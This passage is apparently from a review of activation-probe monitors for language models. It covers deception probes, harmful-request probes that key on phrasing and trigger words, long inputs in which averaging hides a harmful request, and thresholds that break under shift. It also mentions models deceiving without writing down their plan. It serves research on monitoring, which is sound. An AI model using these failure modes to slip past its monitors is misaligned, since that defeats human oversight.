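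This is suggestive, but asking a model whether a prompt is realistic may make it suspect that the prompt isn't. Lying could also involve the same internal state whether or not the model thinks the scene is fictional, in which case role-play would be good training data. Smith and colleagues allow for this possibility but object that nobody can test it without some examples of clearly strategic deception.

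To find such examples, they suggest varying the scenario and checking whether the behaviour depends on what the listener believes. If a trader hides the tip only when its manager has no other way of finding out, the behaviour is harder to explain as a reflex or as obedience to a script. Labels can also come from written reasoning in which a model states its plan to deceive. These labels are usually unambiguous, but probes tend to rely on such explicit statements. A probe that does well on these examples may have learned to detect talk about deception, and would then miss a model that deceives without writing its plan down.

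## Probes for harmful requests, surface patterns and long inputs

Companies that run chatbots can use probes to detect harmful requests with little extra computation, because the chatbot already computes the activations. Like deception probes, these probes can rely on textual cues. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested how much they do. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that probes fitted on short requests can miss nearly every harmful request in very long inputs.

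### High accuracy on familiar datasets

Wang and colleagues took the activation at the last token of each request from the last layer of each of seven Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. They fitted a support vector machine to these activations, which finds the boundary with the widest margin between two classes. Accuracy was above 98% when the training and test requests came from the same two datasets, one harmful and one harmless.

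For the shifted test, they fitted probes on harmless instructions from Alpaca and harmful requests from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, then applied them to three other datasets. Each contains only one class, so accuracy measures how often the probe flags a request at a fixed threshold. The table gives the percentage of requests flagged for three of the models.

| Model | Harmful training data | AdvBench (harmful) | HarmBench (harmful) | Dolly (harmless) |
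|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTailsEval | 41.7 | 29.0 | 14.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 15.2 | 7.5 | 5.8 |
| Gemma-3-27B | BeaverTailsEval | 21.7 | 16.5 | 20.8 |
| Gemma-3-27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 1.2 | 0.0 | 10.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | BeaverTailsEval | 43.4 | 30.5 | 16.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | ForbiddenQuestions | 2.3 | 2.0 | 11.0 |

Across all seven models, the probes caught between 0 and 43.4% of the harmful requests. In 9 of the 14 combinations of model and training data, they flagged a smaller share of HarmBench than of Dolly.

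A badly placed threshold could explain some of this, but Wang and colleagues don't report the AUROCs that would show whether it does. The probe in the fourth row gave 10.2% of the Dolly requests a higher score than every HarmBench request, so its AUROC on these two datasets can't exceed 0.90.

When the harmful prompts come from one dataset and the harmless prompts from another, any difference between the datasets predicts the label, so a probe can learn a shortcut instead of detecting harmfulness. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, a classifier on features of Llama-3.1-8B's activations identified which of 18 datasets a prompt came from with 95.4% accuracy on held-out data, compared with 5.6% for guessing. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, even probes on the first layer reached 94 to 98% without distribution shift, although the model has done little processing by then.

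### What a text-only baseline tests

Wang and colleagues also fitted naive Bayes classifiers, which use only the counts of words and short word sequences in a request. On unshifted data, these classifiers were 84 to 100% accurate, mostly above 95%.

Activations carry information about the words in the input, so a probe can succeed on vocabulary alone. To support the claim that a subspace holds more than vocabulary, researchers need data on which the probe succeeds but a classifier given only the words fails. A control task with random labels can't provide this evidence, as the earlier example of answer length showed.

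Given the naive Bayes scores, the probes' high accuracy on unshifted data is no evidence that they detect anything beyond vocabulary. The scores don't show that the probes use vocabulary, though, since two classifiers can reach 98% accuracy in different ways. Comparing the probes with naive Bayes on the shifted datasets would have been more informative, but Wang and colleagues ran naive Bayes only on unshifted data.

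*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) compares a probe with a support vector machine on weighted word counts under distribution shift. The probe flags conversations in which a mistake could have serious consequences. The word classifier did far worse than the probe on datasets from other sources, so the probe must use something that the word classifier could not learn from the same examples.

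That something may be modest, because a model's activations probably represent "doctor" and "physician" similarly, while a word classifier that has seen only "doctor" in training learns nothing about "physician". A classifier on text embeddings, which also place similar words close together, would be a stricter baseline. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes clearly beat a word classifier on XSTest, a dataset in which alarming words occur in both harmful and harmless requests. Both did worse when applied to OR-Bench, whose prompts come from other authors, and the probes' advantage shrank.

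### Requests with the harm removed

To find out which cues their probes use, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful words in each request with harmless ones while keeping the grammar and length. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe that detects harm should classify these versions as harmless, but the probes fitted on the original harmful requests and either Alpaca or Dolly still flagged 63 to 92% of them.

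GPT-4o then paraphrased the harmless versions of AdvBench and HarmBench, and the probes now classified 83 to 100% of them as harmless. Wang and colleagues call the cue that the probes rely on an instructional pattern, meaning the way a request is phrased and structured. They identify trigger words as a second cue, because the probes also flagged 40 to 80% of harmless XSTest requests, such as "How to kill a Python process", as harmful.

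The rewritten requests don't cleanly separate the effect of phrasing from that of meaning. GPT-4o was instructed to choose replacements that look or sound like the original, such as "lauder clothes" for "launder money". A language model may read such a phrase as a misspelled harmful request, so the probe may be responding partly to meaning. Paraphrasing would then help both by repairing the odd phrases and by changing the structure. Testing natural replacements, along with paraphrases of the harmful originals, would separate these effects. Phrasing almost certainly still matters a great deal, since the probes flagged most of the harmless versions in every combination of model and dataset.

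When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether a request was safe, the answers were 96.5 to 100% accurate, including on AdvBench and HarmBench. They conclude that the models understand harmfulness and that the probes fail to use this understanding. But a model may form part of this judgment only when asked, as Jang and colleagues' probes suggested for the correctness of answers. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) fits this explanation. Adding an instruction to classify the input helped probes on Llama and Gemma rank malicious inputs more accurately, by about three points of AUROC for Gemma. In Qwen, adding neutral text helped about as much as the instruction. The paper describes the result as a more transferable readout, "not a verified concept".

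### One relevant token among ten thousand

A probe gives one score per token, and a monitor has to combine these into one score for the whole input. The simplest way is to average them:

$$f_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^\top h_j$$

where $h_j$ is the activation at token $j$ and $n$ is the number of tokens. Suppose that one token reveals a harmful request and scores 20, every other token scores −1, and the monitor raises an alarm above 0. With 10 tokens, the average is (20 − 9)/10 = 1.1, and the monitor raises an alarm. With 10,000 tokens, it is (20 − 9,999)/10,000 = −0.998, almost the same as the −1 of an entirely harmless input. Lowering the threshold would hardly help, because ordinary differences between long inputs are likely to be larger than 0.002.

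An attention probe averages token scores using learned weights. If the revealing token has $e^5$ (about 148) times the weight of any other token, the score is 18.8 for 10 tokens but −0.69 for 10,000, because the other 9,999 tokens together outweigh it.

Taking the maximum gives 20 at both lengths, but any harmless token can then cause a false alarm. If each has an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of scoring above the threshold, a harmless input of 10 tokens causes a false alarm 0.01% of the time, and one of 10,000 tokens about 9.5% of the time. A compromise is to average over short windows and take the highest average. With 10-token windows, the score in the example is 1.1 at both lengths, and a single harmless token needs a much higher score to cause a false alarm.

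### Designs that survived long inputs

Kramár and colleagues tested such designs on Gemini 2.5 Flash, using probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They fitted most of the probes only on short inputs. The long harmless inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens, and the long harmful ones combined a short request with a large amount of code. All figures are percentages.

| Probe | Short harmful inputs missed | Long harmful inputs missed | Long harmless inputs flagged |
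|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 13.7 | 99.1 | 0.5 |
| Attention | 10.0 | 87.9 | 0.0 |
| Maximum of a moving average | 11.4 | 1.7 | 13.6 |
| MultiMax | 15.3 | 0.4 | 7.8 |
| MultiMax with 20 heads | 9.5 | 0.0 | 82.1 |
| Attention in rolling windows | 8.6 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Attention, also fitted on long inputs | 9.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 |

MultiMax adds up the maxima of several scoring directions, called heads. The rolling-window probe takes an attention-weighted average in every window of 10 tokens and uses the highest average. As expected from the arithmetic above, averages miss the request, maxima find it but raise more false alarms, and windows do well at both finding it and avoiding false alarms. Kramár and colleagues present MultiMax as a fix for attention probes that raise too many false alarms on long inputs, but in their own results, an attention probe raised no false alarms and missed most of the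 harmful inputs.

The moving-average probe missed 1.7% of the long harmful inputs, while the mean probe missed 99.1%. The moving-average probe also learns its weights by training a mean probe, and differs only in how it then combines the token scores. The signal was therefore still present along a direction learned this way, and averaging over the whole input hid it. Someone who saw only the final scores could mistake this failure for a missing concept, a different direction or a moved threshold.

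The last row shows that attention probes can handle long inputs if the training data include some. Including them made training 22 times as expensive, because the activations did not fit into the accelerators' memory. On a set of classification tasks without a shift to longer inputs, attention probes did about as well as the rolling-window design or slightly better, so the windows seem to help specifically with long inputs.

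The figures also depend on how Kramár and colleagues chose the thresholds. They weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as misses and used validation data without long inputs. When they gave misses a fifth of that weight, the mean probe missed all of the long harmful inputs. The rolling-window design missed 10.0% of them and flagged 0.4% of the harmless ones.

Other shifts remained difficult. The rolling-window probe missed 26% of conversations that became harmful only over several turns, which made up only 41 of the 3,175 training examples. It also flagged 11% of harmless conversations about security. The probe and the prompted language models both missed many deliberately disguised requests. Kramár and colleagues then tried using Gemini 2.5 Flash for the 8% of inputs on which the probe was least certain. This combination had a lower weighted error than either monitor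 alone, although the margins of error overlapped.

### Why high-stakes probes transferred better

McKenzie and colleagues had GPT-4o write about 8,000 training examples and fitted probes on one middle layer of Llama-3.3-70B. The probes' AUROC was above 0.99 on held-out examples of the same kind and averaged 0.916 on six outside datasets, including medical notes, social media posts and conversations with chatbots.

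In a five-week student project, Wiryadi (2026) translated the outside datasets into Indonesian, a language absent from the training data. The mean AUROC fell from 0.905 to 0.896 on Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.897 to 0.887 on Gemma 3 12B. This is also good evidence that the probe doesn't rely only on vocabulary, since few of the words it saw in training appear in the Indonesian text. But translation leaves the topic and situation unchanged, so the test can't detect shortcuts based on content. Wiryadi found a larger loss of 6 to 13% between the synthetic data and the outside datasets.

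These results differ from those of Wang and colleagues partly because one group reports AUROC and the other reports accuracy at a fixed threshold. The labels also differ, since the topic often shows whether a situation is serious, while a harmful request can closely resemble a harmless one. McKenzie and colleagues also removed ambiguous examples from both the training and test sets, which makes the task easier than monitoring real conversations.

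The variety of the training data probably matters more than the label. McKenzie and colleagues' examples cover dozens of topics, four languages and several tones, styles and lengths. GPT-4o wrote the high-stakes and low-stakes examples in pairs, instructed to make each pair as similar as possible, and the researchers discarded examples that single words such as "trivial" gave away. As a result, the label did not coincide with the source of the text, whereas in Wang and colleagues' data it did. *Latent Undertow* (2026) supports this explanation. It tested probes that classify prompts by intent, leaving each of 29 datasets out of training in turn. The best design had a mean AUROC of 0.918 on the held-out datasets, compared with 0.998 without shift. The 0.918 is almost exactly McKenzie and colleagues' result, with a label closer to harmfulness.

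The size of the change in length better explains the contrast with Kramár and colleagues' results. McKenzie and colleagues' outside datasets use quite different vocabulary from the training data, but their average length is at most 804 tokens, about eight times that of the synthetic examples. In Kramár and colleagues' work, length increases at least ninetyfold, from fewer than 10,000 tokens to 900,000. The evidence for high stakes is also spread over a conversation, and averaging token scores worked better than taking the maximum on McKenzie and colleagues' data, so the best way to combine scores depends on where in the text the evidence lies.

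### A useful monitor and the meaning of its subspace

A monitor can work well with any cue that stays correlated with the label in the text it will read. Suppose a probe for high-stakes conversations detected only how much a conversation is about illness, weapons or large sums of money. It could still rank most serious conversations above most trivial ones in several datasets, and a company could use it to choose conversations for closer review. But it would be wrong to say that the probe's direction represents stakes, because it would represent a group of topics.

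McKenzie and colleagues found errors of this sort in handwritten examples. The probe classified a question about leaving through emergency exit doors with a food delivery as high-stakes, and changed its classification when they removed the word "emergency". The probe can still be useful, because most conversations that mention an emergency may well be serious. But these examples show that a probe with a mean AUROC of 0.916 can still respond to cues other than the stakes. To find out what the direction represents, one would need pairs of texts that share a topic and vocabulary but differ in their stakes, and interventions that test whether the model uses the direction.

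Finding the same direction repeatedly does not show that it will generalize. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect whether a passage contains the answer to a question. Probes from different random seeds had very similar directions and reached 85 to 90% accuracy on the original dataset, but they transferred well to some other kinds of unanswerable question and badly to others.

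### Thresholds that no longer work

AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, but a monitor uses only one. With a threshold that flags 1% of low-stakes conversations, McKenzie and colleagues' best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones. If one conversation in 1,000 is high-stakes, then out of 100,000 conversations the monitor would catch 43 of the 100 high-stakes ones and raise 999 false alarms. That may be acceptable if a larger model checks every alarm, but not if each alarm blocks a user.

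A shift in all the scores can make a fixed threshold much less accurate without changing the AUROC. Suppose that scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and that the mean is 0 for harmless requests and 3 for harmful ones. The AUROC is 0.98, and a threshold of 1.64 catches 91% of harmful requests while flagging 5% of harmless ones. If all scores fall by 2 on new data, the same threshold catches only 26% of harmful requests. If they rise by 2, it flags 64% of harmless ones.

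Researchers have found both missed harmful requests and false alarms when the prompts change. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) describes a monitor whose AUROC fell by at most 0.03 when requests were reworded. Yet with one type of rewording, it flagged only 11% of the requests it had flagged in plain form. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, thresholds that caught 90% of the unsafe XSTest prompts caught 19 to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench. *Beyond AUROC* set thresholds for a 5% false alarm rate on Dolly, but they exceeded that rate on prompts from real users, which tend to score higher. Calibrating on equally small samples of real-user prompts gave fewer false alarms, so sample size alone did not explain the excess.

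McKenzie and colleagues partly avoid the problem when they combine their probe with a larger model. They send the larger model the conversations whose scores are closest to the median, because their probes tend to underestimate the stakes and a score of 0.5 does not mark the point of greatest uncertainty. If all scores shift by the same amount, the median shifts with them and the larger model receives the same conversations. But the median also moves when high-stakes conversations become more common, even if the probe is as accurate as before.
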